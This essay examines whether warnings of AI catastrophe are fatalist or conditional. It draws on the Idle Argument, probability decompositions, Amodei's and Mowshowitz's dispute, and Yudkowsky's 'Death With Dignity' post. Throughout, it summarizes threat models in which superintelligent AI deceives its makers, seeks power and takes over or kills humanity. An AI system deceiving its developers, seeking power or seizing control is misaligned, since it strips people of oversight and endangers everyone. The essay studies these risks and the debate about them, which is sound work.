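# Are Warnings of AI Catastrophe Fatalist or Conditional?

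## What fatalism is, and how it differs from pessimism and warning

A number of researchers, writers and company heads warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. Most of them worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built such a system. Critics often call the people who give these warnings fatalists, who have given up on the future and invite everyone else to give up too. Those accused usually reply that their warnings are conditional. They describe what will happen if companies build superintelligence, in the hope that companies will not build it. A few philosophers argue instead that people can avert a catastrophe only by announcing it as certain.

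This dispute is partly about words. Writers on both sides use "fatalist", "pessimist" and "doomer" almost interchangeably, although a person can easily be one without being the others.

### Fatalism and its neighbours

A doctor tells a fifty-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day since he was twenty that smoking will kill him if he continues. This is a conditional warning, a statement that harm will follow if someone does a certain thing, made to dissuade them from doing it. If the man quits and lives to ninety, nobody will think the doctor was wrong.

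Suppose she tells him instead that he will be dead within ten years. This is a prediction with no stated condition, though she may still have one in mind. Perhaps she has watched him fail to quit four times and expects him to fail again. Or perhaps the disease is so advanced that quitting would no longer help, in which case she is making an inevitability claim, a statement that something will happen whatever people do. The words are the same in both cases, so he would have to ask which she means.

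A smoker's brother puts the smoker's chances of reaching seventy at one in ten. The brother is a pessimist because he expects a bad outcome, but he still hides the cigarettes every morning because he thinks he can improve the odds. The smoker lies awake at night feeling that it is all over. He is in despair, which is a loss of hope rather than a belief about his lungs, and he might well agree that quitting would add years to his life. Only his friend at the bar is a fatalist. The friend cheerfully lights another cigarette because he believes that quitting would not change when he dies.

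Philosophers use the word "fatalism" more narrowly than the friend does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, the word commonly means an attitude of resignation towards events that people think inevitable, while philosophers usually mean the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do. Craig (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, adds another sense, that human choice and action have no influence on future events. Craig finds this barely coherent on the face of it and suspects that it merely expresses resigned acceptance. That seems a fair objection to fatalism about everything, since the friend who decides to light a cigarette has influenced the future, but it has much less force against fatalism about one particular event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* allows for versions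 on which only some events are destined to occur "no matter what we do", and the dispute over AI requires only a version like this. Here, fatalism means the view that an outcome will come about whatever anyone does, so a person can be a fatalist about a single catastrophe and still believe that choices influence other events.

Determinism differs from fatalism, though the two are easy to confuse. The world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes after. In a deterministic world, the man's past and the present state of his brain already settle whether he throws the packet away tonight. But if he does throw it away, his lungs will do better because he did, and they would have done worse if he had kept it. The doctor's conditional warning can therefore be true even if determinism is, but fatalism about the man's lungs rules it out.

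Determinism also differs from predictability. A chaotic system can follow exact laws and still be impossible to forecast, while parts of an undetermined world might be easy to forecast.

An old worry about fate is that if a prediction is already true, nobody can prevent what it predicts. Aristotle's example was a sea battle. If one person says there will be a battle tomorrow and another says there will not, it seems that one of them must already be right, and that nobody can now change the outcome. On the most common reading, Aristotle avoided this conclusion by denying that such statements are true or false before the event. Many people would find that hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the Grand National the next year. We would naturally say that this person was right in 1972, without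 supposing that the victory was inevitable. The race, which had yet to take place, made the statement true.

The ancient sceptic Carneades took much the same view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* illustrates it with a man who develops cancer, seeks treatment, recovers, and dies of something else at 100. Anyone who had predicted decades earlier that he would not die of cancer would have been right, because he went to the doctor. So a forecast of disaster can be correct even if the disaster could have been prevented.

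### The Idle Argument

The friend at the bar has a respectable ancestor. Cicero set out the so-called Idle Argument in his treatise *On Fate*, which the website Logic Museum reproduces with an English translation. It runs as follows:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
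3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero says the argument got its name because people who followed it would live a life of complete inaction. He adds that it doesn't need the word "fate". Saying instead that "it has been true from all eternity that you will recover" makes the argument no better or worse.

The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC. He believed that everything happens by fate, so he could hardly reject the third step. He objected instead to the words "whether or not". Some outcomes, he said, are simple. If Socrates is going to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other outcomes depend on something else. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it does not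 follow that he will wrestle with or without an opponent. Recovery from an illness is often like this, since the patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because the doctor came. Cicero's translator renders Chrysippus' term as "condestinate", and modern writers tend to say "co-fated".

But the Stoics also had an image that illustrates fatalism well. A dog tied to a moving cart can trot along or let the cart drag it, and it ends up in the same place either way, so its choice affects only how unpleasant the trip is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Chrysippus meant the image this way, because it would imply that action is futile, which he denied.

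The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges Chrysippus's reply exactly right as an answer to the Idle Argument, but notes that it shows only that this argument fails to establish a problem for deliberation. Fatalism may still create one in some other way. The version of the argument without the word "fated" plainly goes wrong too, though it is surprisingly unclear where. Carneades objected that if prior causes bring about every event, then necessity governs everything and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the Idle Argument as an effective objection to the Stoics. These objections bear on whether Stoics are entitled to the reply, since they believe that the patient's phone call is fated as well as his recovery. People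 who do not believe that everything is fated can use the distinction between simple and tied outcomes without facing that problem.

Decision theory also explains the flaw in this argument, which misuses dominance reasoning. Dominance reasoning favors an option because it is better in every case, and it is sound only when the choice does not affect which case you end up in. Suppose the doctor charges a fee. If you are going to recover, you would rather recover and keep the money, and if you are going to die, you would rather leave the money to your children, so not calling is better in both cases. But if calling the doctor raises the chance of recovery from, say, 20 percent to 80 percent, this comparison is no guide to what to do, and you should pay the fee.

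### Who expects catastrophe, and who is a "doomer"

On a high-doom view, AI catastrophe is more likely than not on the present course. The best-known proponents of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Kraus (2025) summarizes their argument in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They argue that because engineers train modern AI systems rather than design them line by line, they cannot read off a system's goals or reliably set them. A superintelligence trained this way would pursue strange aims, have little reason to keep humans around, and win any conflict. In their view, if any group anywhere builds one with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth dies. Yudkowsky and Soares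 therefore want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence. Kraus thinks their confidence is premature, but he does not think the sceptics have won either.

"Doomer" is a much looser word, which people use, mostly as an insult, for at least three groups. The first group thinks AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice. It is large and includes the scientists and heads of AI companies who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. The second group, which includes Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, expects the worst and tries to prevent it, as the smoker's brother does. The third group is resigned, like the friend at the bar, and regards doom as certain and prevention as a waste of effort. In arguments about climate change the word usually has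 this third meaning, and readers who know it from there may well assume it means the same here, but such resignation seems to be uncommon among people who write about AI risk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "doomerism" more broadly still, to cover a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks.

### A test for fatalism

The Idle Argument failed because the patient's chance of recovery depended on what the patient did. The test for anyone who talks about AI catastrophe is likewise whether they think its probability depends on what people do. Fatalism is the claim that this probability is the same under every available action, however high or low it is.

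Let D be the catastrophe and B the building of superintelligence soon, with present methods. "Not B" then covers several futures, among them a world that never builds it and a world that builds it much later with better methods. The overall probability of catastrophe splits into two parts:

P(D) = P(D|B) P(B) + P(D|not B) P(not B)

P(D|B) is the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligent AI, and P(D|not B) is the probability if nobody does. P(D|not B) need not be zero, because AI could do enormous damage without being superintelligent. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, keeps a *List of p(doom) values* that includes a new biological weapon made by AI and a nuclear war caused by AI among the possible meanings of doom.

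To illustrate the test, suppose a person believes that P(D|B) is 0.95, P(D|not B) is 0.05, and P(B) is 0.9. Then P(D) is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. If states sign a treaty that cuts P(B) to 0.3 (treaties are imperfect, so it would not fall to zero), P(D) falls to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.32. This person is very pessimistic about a world without a treaty but believes that a treaty would greatly reduce the risk. A fatalist may also put P(D) at 0.86, but would not lower it if states signed the treaty.

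With a little rearrangement the formula becomes

P(D) = P(D|not B) + [P(D|B) − P(D|not B)] × P(B)

which for the numbers above is 0.05 + 0.9 × P(B). Every ten points off the chance of building take nine points off the chance of catastrophe. More generally, a treaty that works only by making B less likely lowers P(D) by the gap between the two conditional probabilities, multiplied by the drop in P(B). A product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, so there are two places where fatalism can enter. Somebody may hold that the harm does not depend on B, which makes the gap zero. Or somebody may hold that B is beyond anyone's influence, and then the drop is zero however wide the gap.

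| Position (illustrative numbers) | P(D) if built | P(D) if not built | P(B), no treaty → treaty | P(D), no treaty → treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional warning | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.86 → 0.32 |
| Harm does not depend on building | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Nobody can influence building | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Things will go well whatever we do | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.02 → 0.02 |

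The last row is there because a fatalist need not be gloomy. Someone who is sure that AI will turn out fine under any policy is usually called an optimist, but fails the test in the same way as someone who is sure that AI will kill us under any policy.

In practice, the two routes to fatalism attract different people. Hardly anyone argues that an AI catastrophe would arrive just as surely if nobody built the dangerous systems, but many people argue that somebody will build them regardless, because a rival company or country will go ahead if we hold back. Whether they are right depends on facts about companies, governments and chips, so no definition can settle it. A person can make this argument without fearing AI, and people who favour building the systems also use it.

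Someone can believe that P(B) is fixed without being a fatalist about catastrophe. A person who thinks building is 90 percent likely, whatever governments do, may still believe that research could make the result safer. If safety work cut P(D|B) from 0.95 to 0.5, P(D) would fall from 0.86 to about 0.46 with P(B) unchanged. Someone who thinks building is beyond influence is a fatalist about catastrophe only if they also think nothing can make it much safer. The treaty example assumes that a treaty changes only P(B), but a ban could also change P(D|B). It might lower P(D|B) by buying time for safety research, or raise it by driving work into secret, less careful laboratories, though at 0.95 it has little room to rise.

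Two of Kraus's three unsettled questions concern P(D|B): how hard it is to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, and whether a hostile one would succeed against humanity. The third, what happens before anyone builds such a system, also concerns P(B), since he thinks visible disruptions could alarm the public and lead governments to act. A critic can use all three to argue for a much lower P(D) without accusing anyone of fatalism, because a person can be badly wrong about P(D|B) and still think that everything depends on what people do.

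The test also has to allow for degrees. A campaigner might accept the first row of the table but think that even the greatest possible political effort would lower P(B) only from 0.9 to 0.88. P(D) would then fall from 0.86 to 0.842. This view is close to fatalism, but if D means the death of all 8.3 billion people alive, a drop of 0.018 would save about 150 million lives in expectation, so the campaigner can expect to fail and still have good reason to try. The definition also refers to what "anyone" could do, so a citizen who believes, probably correctly, that her own letter to a legislator will change nothing is a fatalist only if she also believes that nothing governments and companies could do together would change anything.

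We therefore can't learn much about whether someone is a fatalist from their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI catastrophe. Kraus recalls that Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of dying at the hands of AI. Someone could give that number because they believe the catastrophe is unavoidable, or because they believe people could avoid it but almost certainly won't. Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) as a measure.

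PauseAI notes that people who quote p(doom) do not share a definition and often leave out the time horizon. A deeper difficulty is that two people can give the same figure while disagreeing about whether a pause is possible. In PauseAI's list, a note beside the 40 percent given by its founder, Joep Meindertsma, says that the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of 'we can pause'". His figure therefore already accounts for a substantial chance that the world never builds the dangerous system, and his probability of catastrophe if it does must be a good deal higher. For example, if he gave the world an even chance of pausing and thought a paused world safe, his probability of catastrophe if the system is built, P(D|B), would have to be 0.8. Somebody else might say 40 percent because he is certain that companies will build superintelligence and thinks the world has a 60 percent chance of surviving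 it. On these assumptions, a pause that was sure to hold would reduce Meindertsma's figure to zero, while the other person would stay at 40 percent because he thinks no such pause is possible.

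## The charge of fatalism and the despairing statements behind it

Dario Amodei began his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, with advice on how to discuss them, and his first item was to avoid doomerism. For him, doomerism includes the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

He is hard to dismiss as complacent. In the same essay he argues that a large population of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and that companies could build such a population in as little as a year or two. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

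### Amodei's case and Mowshowitz's answer

Amodei makes two arguments against the people he calls doomers, none of whom he names. One is about how they talk. His impression is that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, people with little sense got much of the attention, often through lurid social media posts, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed and the subject became polarised. By 2025 and 2026 politicians were thinking mostly about AI's opportunities, although the danger had come closer.

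Amodei's other argument concerns what they believe. Many of them, he writes, hold that something in the training of powerful AI will inevitably lead it to seek power or deceive humans. They usually reason that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power in general and will keep doing so in the real world. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague conceptual argument for definitive proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike personas from their training text, and he sees little sign of the single narrow goal that he thinks the argument assumes. He denies that misaligned AI is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He does accept a milder version, in which models behave strangely and some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive. On this version, people can worry about disaster without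 claiming that it will definitely happen.

This second argument is about P(D|B), the probability of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence. A doomer who accepted it would have to lower that probability, perhaps by a lot, but the argument gives no reason to think the doomer was a fatalist beforehand.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes much of the essay he reviews in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, but he calls "doomerism" a slur, or at minimum an ad hominem attack. He is not surprised that the future sounds like science fiction when companies are trying to build minds more capable than ours. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and partly on the passage of time, since people relax when a predicted disaster has not happened yet. He concedes that his own side made some mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling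 for a pause and several model bills that would have regulated AI systems that were too small, but he thinks people worried about AI have shown extraordinary restraint overall. He also dislikes hearing someone who rejects the idea that doom is inevitable say that others will build powerful AI regardless.

Neither man offers much evidence about the backlash. Amodei presents his account as an impression, and Mowshowitz asserts his more heatedly. Both causes could easily have contributed, and companies with a lot of money at stake would presumably have lobbied against regulation even if every doomer had been tactful.

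Mowshowitz is more convincing when he says that Amodei misstates the argument of people worried about AI. He quotes Yudkowsky, who explains that writers describe an AI that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to explain, and that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals would be just as dangerous. He also quotes Harlan Stewart of MIRI, who complains that Amodei never says which critics he means. That makes it hard to check whether anyone holds the belief in inevitable doom that Amodei condemns. But Mowshowitz says little about Amodei's claim that this belief is self-fulfilling.

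### "Would" and "will"

Zach Robinson criticized Yudkowsky and Soares by name. He heads the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing Anthropic's board. When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, he wrote on social media that he was grateful to them for pushing AI safety into the mainstream but thought they were wrong about doom being inevitable. He said that presenting doom as a foregone conclusion does not help solve the problem. He pointed out that in 2022 superforecasters and AI researchers had put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4 to 3 percent. He still took the risk seriously, adding that most of us would refuse even a 0.3 percent chance of the people we love dying.

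An argument followed on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. One user said that Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly deny that doom is inevitable about four times in the book, and supposed that Robinson had not read it. Another pointed out that the book's title is itself conditional. A user more sympathetic to Robinson replied that Yudkowsky and Soares do think doom is practically inevitable if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that a moderate who rejected even this would say something similar to what Robinson said. Others suspected Robinson of leaving his criticism ambiguous, so that people who had not read the book would conclude that it declared extinction certain, while he could tell anyone who objected that he had only disputed the conditional claim.

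Robinson's wording is hard to defend, because he attributes to the authors a claim they deny and leaves out the condition they insist on. He and the authors still disagree, again about P(D|B). The forecasts he quotes cannot settle this, because they estimate the overall probability of D. A forecaster who was sure that nobody would build superintelligence this century could agree with the whole book and still answer 1 percent. Most of the forecasters probably did not reason that way, but we cannot tell from the figure alone.

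He also worried that if we are certain AI will kill us all, we will give its potential benefits no weight. A user answered that the choice is between ending scarcity now with a high risk of extinction and ending it later with a much lower risk. On that view, a pause mostly delays the benefits.

A WIRED journalist made a better-founded complaint. He interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares that same month, and both told him they expected superintelligence to kill them. The subtitle of their book is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. He suggested that "Would" should have been "Will", since even they did not believe the world would do what was needed to stop it.

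"Would" corresponds to P(D|B), and "will" to P(D), the overall probability. If the authors think it very likely that somebody will build the thing, then "will" is a fair summary of their forecast. This makes them pessimists, like the smoker's brother, but they would be fatalists only if they thought that nobody could change the outcome. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), the New York Times article that reported Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent figure, has a headline that unintentionally supports this distinction, since someone who believed that a shutdown would make no difference would have no reason to want one.

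### Four complaints under one word

When critics call somebody a fatalist or a doomer, they may be making any of four complaints:

1. The claim has no condition. The speaker announces extinction the way an astronomer announces an eclipse.
2. The claim has a condition, but the speaker treats the condition as sure to be met.
3. The speaker thinks that nothing useful is left to do.
4. Saying such things helps to bring the catastrophe about.

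Robinson complains that the condition is missing, and the WIRED writer complains that the authors assume it will be met. Someone can omit the condition, or assume it will be met, without being a fatalist. The astronomer's tone may just be careless, and a person can be sure that companies will build superintelligence because governments won't stop them, while believing that governments could. That person is a pessimist, and would be a fatalist only if they thought governments couldn't stop the companies. In conversation it is easy to slide from "they won't" to "they can't".

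The complaint that nothing useful is left to do comes closest to fatalism as defined here. However, a person who says this may believe that actions still have an effect, but one so small that it feels like none.

The last complaint is about the audience, not the speaker's beliefs, so it could be true even of someone who carefully made every statement conditional.

### How a prophecy of doom might fulfil itself

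Amodei does not explain how belief in doom fulfils itself, but the natural way to fill in the steps is this:

1. People can prevent the catastrophe, but only if enough of them work at it.
2. Prominent people announce that it is certain.
3. Part of the audience believes them.
4. Those who believe it see no point in prevention, so researchers change fields, donors keep their money, and officials turn to problems they think they can solve.
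5. Less prevention takes place, and the catastrophe becomes more likely.

The first step explains how Amodei can call the belief both false and self-fulfilling. The belief is false when people first express it, because prevention is still possible, but it becomes closer to true as more people accept it. If nobody could prevent the catastrophe, announcing it would not do this kind of harm.

The earlier treaty example gives a sense of the size of the effect. In it, P(D) was 0.32 with a treaty and 0.86 without. If campaigners have a 30 percent chance of getting the treaty, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.3 × 0.32 + 0.7 × 0.86, or about 0.70. If talk of certain doom discourages so many of them that the chance of a treaty drops to 10 percent, the overall probability rises to about 0.81. Those who predicted certain doom would then have made catastrophe more likely, and they may well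 take the higher probability as confirmation.

In the 2022 post discussed below, Yudkowsky imagines managers at an AI company who reason like the patient in the Idle Argument. Researchers at the company detect signs that a system is planning to deceive them. The managers decide to carry on anyway, partly because they think that if the gloomy prophecies are true, nobody can do anything about it.

Prophecies of doom can do harm without causing resignation. Amodei gives more detail about backlash, where the audience finds the prophets ridiculous and stops listening to anybody who worries about AI. The third step then fails because hardly anyone believes the prophecy, but prevention still suffers. People who become convinced that someone will build the machine may also decide that it had better be them, which raises P(B). People in despair may try something reckless.

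Alarm could also lower the overall probability. If it raised the chance of a treaty from 30 to 50 percent, the probability would fall from 0.70 to 0.59. Whether alarm discourages people more than it rouses them is an empirical question, and this report discusses the evidence later.

This depends on what people hear, which may differ from what the speaker said. An audience that hears "everyone dies" but misses "if anyone builds it" could lose heart just as surely as if the warning had no condition. So if Amodei is right about the danger, critics who retell a conditional warning as a prediction of certain doom add to that danger.

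### "Death With Dignity"

During the argument over Robinson's posts, one user remarked that Yudkowsky had published something that did seem to assert inevitable doom. "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, is probably the most despairing text by any leading figure in the field.

Yudkowsky began by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve, or even try very hard to solve, the alignment problem of building AI whose goals its makers can rely on. He considered survival unattainable, writing that doubling our chances would take them "from 0% to 0%", and said people should concentrate on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. MIRI had failed to solve the problem, he wrote, and other researchers' work would at best allow someone to issue a speculative warning that managers would ignore. He predicted that if the AI companies DeepMind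 and Anthropic both understood the danger and held back, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

The date made people wonder how much of this he meant. At the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" When the reader asks how to decide which version of the world to live in, Yudkowsky says to work out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares had both endorsed, that the title was a joke, since MIRI had adopted no such strategy, and so was the answer about April Fool's Day. The colleague said the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, although he did not mean phrases like "0%" literally.

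Yudkowsky had practical reasons for writing so bleakly. He thought that people facing terrible odds protect themselves with convenient assumptions. A researcher whose plan works only if a certain worry is unfounded might reason that if the worry is justified, everyone is dead anyway, so she may as well assume it is unfounded. Yudkowsky objected that people do this again each time they meet an unpleasant fact, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If three independent assumptions each have a one in five chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1 percent. He wanted people to stay in what he called reality so that they could use any lucky surprise that came.

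He was also worried about motivation, and about desperate people abandoning their ethics for schemes that would not work. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary by another forum user, lists three options for someone discouraged by how unlikely survival looks. They can change their psychology, which is hard. They can change their beliefs, which the forum user says is what people usually call hope. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposed, from ensuring that humanity survives to improving the odds that it does. They would probably fail at the first goal, but they can make progress on the second right away.

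### The unit of dignity

Yudkowsky defined the unit of dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log odds, in bits, are

L = log₂( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

An action that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit of dignity, whatever the starting odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent changes the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, a factor of 2.02, which adds 1.01 bits. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent changes the odds from 1 to 51/49, a factor of 1.04, which adds only 0.06 bits. Each change adds one percentage point and, with 8.3 billion people alive, saves 83 million lives in expectation, but the first adds more than seventeen times as much dignity as the second.

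So the unit is a poor measure of how much good somebody has done, but it is useful for keeping count when the odds are bad. Yudkowsky pictures progress on an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom and top and steep in the middle. Effort moves humanity steadily along the horizontal axis, but near the bottom the probability on the vertical axis barely changes, so people conclude that their work is achieving nothing. The table shows how much a single bit changes the probability at different points on the curve.

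| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Bits also add up, so seven projects worth one bit each would raise a 1 percent chance of survival to 56 percent. Yudkowsky has his imaginary reader ask whether enough dignity would mean that we don't die at all. He replies that in principle it would, but tells the reader not to get their hopes up. He expects a handful of projects worth a few bits, then more bad news, and then human extinction.

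One reader raised a good objection to measuring progress in bits. If you might be wrong about the odds, you should favour projects that would help if things are better than you think, because a bit raises the chance of survival most in that case. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that the chance of survival is 1 percent, and allow a 10 percent chance that it is really 50 percent. One more bit then adds about 2.5 percentage points on average, and roughly two thirds of that gain comes from the hopeful case. Someone counting bits would miss this because they would treat both cases alike.

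People can gain dignity in Yudkowsky's sense only if they can change the probability of catastrophe, which a fatalist denies. If humanity's chance of survival were exactly zero, the log odds would be minus infinity, and no number of bits would change them. If the chance were above zero but fixed, no project would gain any dignity. When Yudkowsky's imaginary reader asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he answers "Don't be ridiculous" and asks how that would increase the log odds.

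The post passes the test, but parts of it pass only narrowly, and the passage about Facebook comes closest to failing. He says there that if two leading companies stopped, the world would still end about a year later, so he reasons about building as people do who think a rival will always go ahead. He does not discuss a treaty that would bind Facebook too, and he says that the problem is not primarily social and political. His remaining hope is that better research, or some error in his own model of the problem, will reduce the danger of whatever people build. His position is close to that of the campaigner who could barely lower P(B), except that his small hope is for a lower P(D|B).

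He is also plainly in some despair. He writes that he burned himself out when he thought humanity's chances were closer to even, and that he is taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He immediately adds that whoever fights slightly longer dies with slightly more dignity.

### How readers took it

Many readers took the post as surrender, despite what its unit of measurement implied. The first commenter's reply was blunt and obscene. They said that, on an emotional level, trying to help humanity die with dignity amounted to giving up. Another reader could not see how the post would make anyone happier or more productive, and was baffled by how many people had voted for it. A third said it had brought them to tears, and suggested that MIRI provide guidance on mental health, if only because distressed researchers get less done. In a related discussion, someone proposed a guide to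 setting up a web browser to replace the word "dignity" with something sillier.

Not everyone lost heart. One reader said that the post, together with another report on alignment research, had finally convinced them to try to work on the problem. A climate activist said that their movement had come to treat paralysing depression among members as a primary threat and had devoted whole task forces to it, with good results. The activist said the movement had also found that people did not need optimism to keep acting.

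Some responses were reckless in the way Yudkowsky had hoped to prevent. One commenter proposed risky last-ditch schemes, including a pair of researchers on methamphetamine and LSD, one of whom would control an electrode wired to the other's pleasure centres. Someone asked in reply whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway. Another commenter could imagine a third world war being a great thing, because each side would bomb the other's chip factories. It is hard to say how serious these comments were, but they suggest that talk of hopelessness can lead to recklessness rather than passivity.

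In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish granted that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right goal is to maximise the log odds of survival. He objected to Yudkowsky's frame, which he found demotivating and depressing, and pointed out that "death with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. His alternative slogan comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can try to limit the damage, which almost always fails, or can work out which cards would still let them win, called "outs", and play as though one of them is coming. Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differed.

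In the comments on Ladish's post, several people objected that card players know what their outs are, while nobody knows what would save humanity from AI. Someone who mistakes a bad plan for the only remaining out may do great damage, and plans that do huge damage are much easier to think of than plans that solve the problem. One commenter defended Yudkowsky's use of "dignity", arguing that when two plans both seem to leave no chance of survival, we may be better at sensing which is more dignified than which is less likely to lead to death. Ladish worried more about people who stop making plans. The day before, he had spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan will fail. This is a secondhand account of one unnamed person, but it describes the step from belief to inaction that the charge of self-fulfilment depends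 on.

The comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed addressed the suspicion that MIRI had given up. Its author called that "obviously" false, and also denied that MIRI had made pessimism part of its identity or required it of researchers. MIRI's research leaders did mostly think humanity's chances were very low, but the staff were more divided. Five had answered a survey the year before, estimating the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent, though such a small sample might be skewed either way.

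The same colleague's report about Soares is more telling. According to a newspaper in 2014, Soares saw only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico, his estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10 percent because the spirit of cooperation there and the competence of some key people had impressed him. He lowered it again when the political situation worsened and he decided those people were less competent than he had thought. A fatalist about AI would have had no reason to change his estimate based on how well the people in charge were cooperating.

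### From alignment to the brakes

The cryptocurrency podcast Bankless interviewed Yudkowsky in February 2023 and called the episode "We're All Gonna Die", an unconditional prediction. The reasons he gave for his gloom were more specific. In a follow-up session, transcribed by fans as *Transcript Yudkowsky on Bankless follow up Q and A*, he said that it is not easy to point to a particular thing inside an AI's understanding, and that there is currently no obvious way to promote that part of it. The word "currently" limits the complaint to the methods of 2023, which researchers might improve on, though he clearly doubted that they would do so in time.

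*MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan Stewart, 2024) reported that over the next year MIRI's leaders had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, relatively speaking, more hopeful about stopping the technology. Their new top priority was public communication and policy change. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had treated persuasion as nearly irrelevant, because someone else would build the machine if the companies that listened held back. In terms of the test, MIRI's leaders had nearly given up on lowering P(D|B) and had turned to lowering P(B).

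Journalists often noticed only the despair in these warnings. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic, Wong (2025) wrote that the doomers were tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". Soares had told him that the industry was moving so fast that the world had run out of time to put sufficient technological safeguards in place. Wong wrote that all that was left was to raise the alarm. But raising the alarm makes little sense for a fatalist, because it is meant for people who can still escape the danger.

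A radio report the following month was more accurate. WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* reported that Soares and a colleague had given up on alignment and, as a last resort, written a book pleading with humanity to brake hard. Soares told the reporter he could not say when the end would come, but that it might be in a couple of years or a dozen. Michigan Public (2025), which carried the same story, captioned his photograph with his warning that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI. This belief is frightening, but it implies that some time remains.

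## The reply that the claim is conditional

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out most of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. In the text they limit the warning to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything remotely like today's understanding of AI. A LessWrong user who defends the book in *The title is reasonable* explains that "it" means an AI smart enough to be confident of defeating humanity, which excludes today's chatbots and systems that only do biomedical research. The user takes "current techniques" to mean training that grows an AI in ways its makers cannot predict, and fairly complains that Yudkowsky and Soares are a little unclear about this. Somebody who expects researchers to learn how to predict what the next system will do, or expects companies to stop before building anything so dangerous, does not contradict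 the thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares also make no confident claim about when superintelligence will arrive.

"Anyone" means that the builder's good intentions don't help. On the book's website, the two authors answer the question *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* by writing that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

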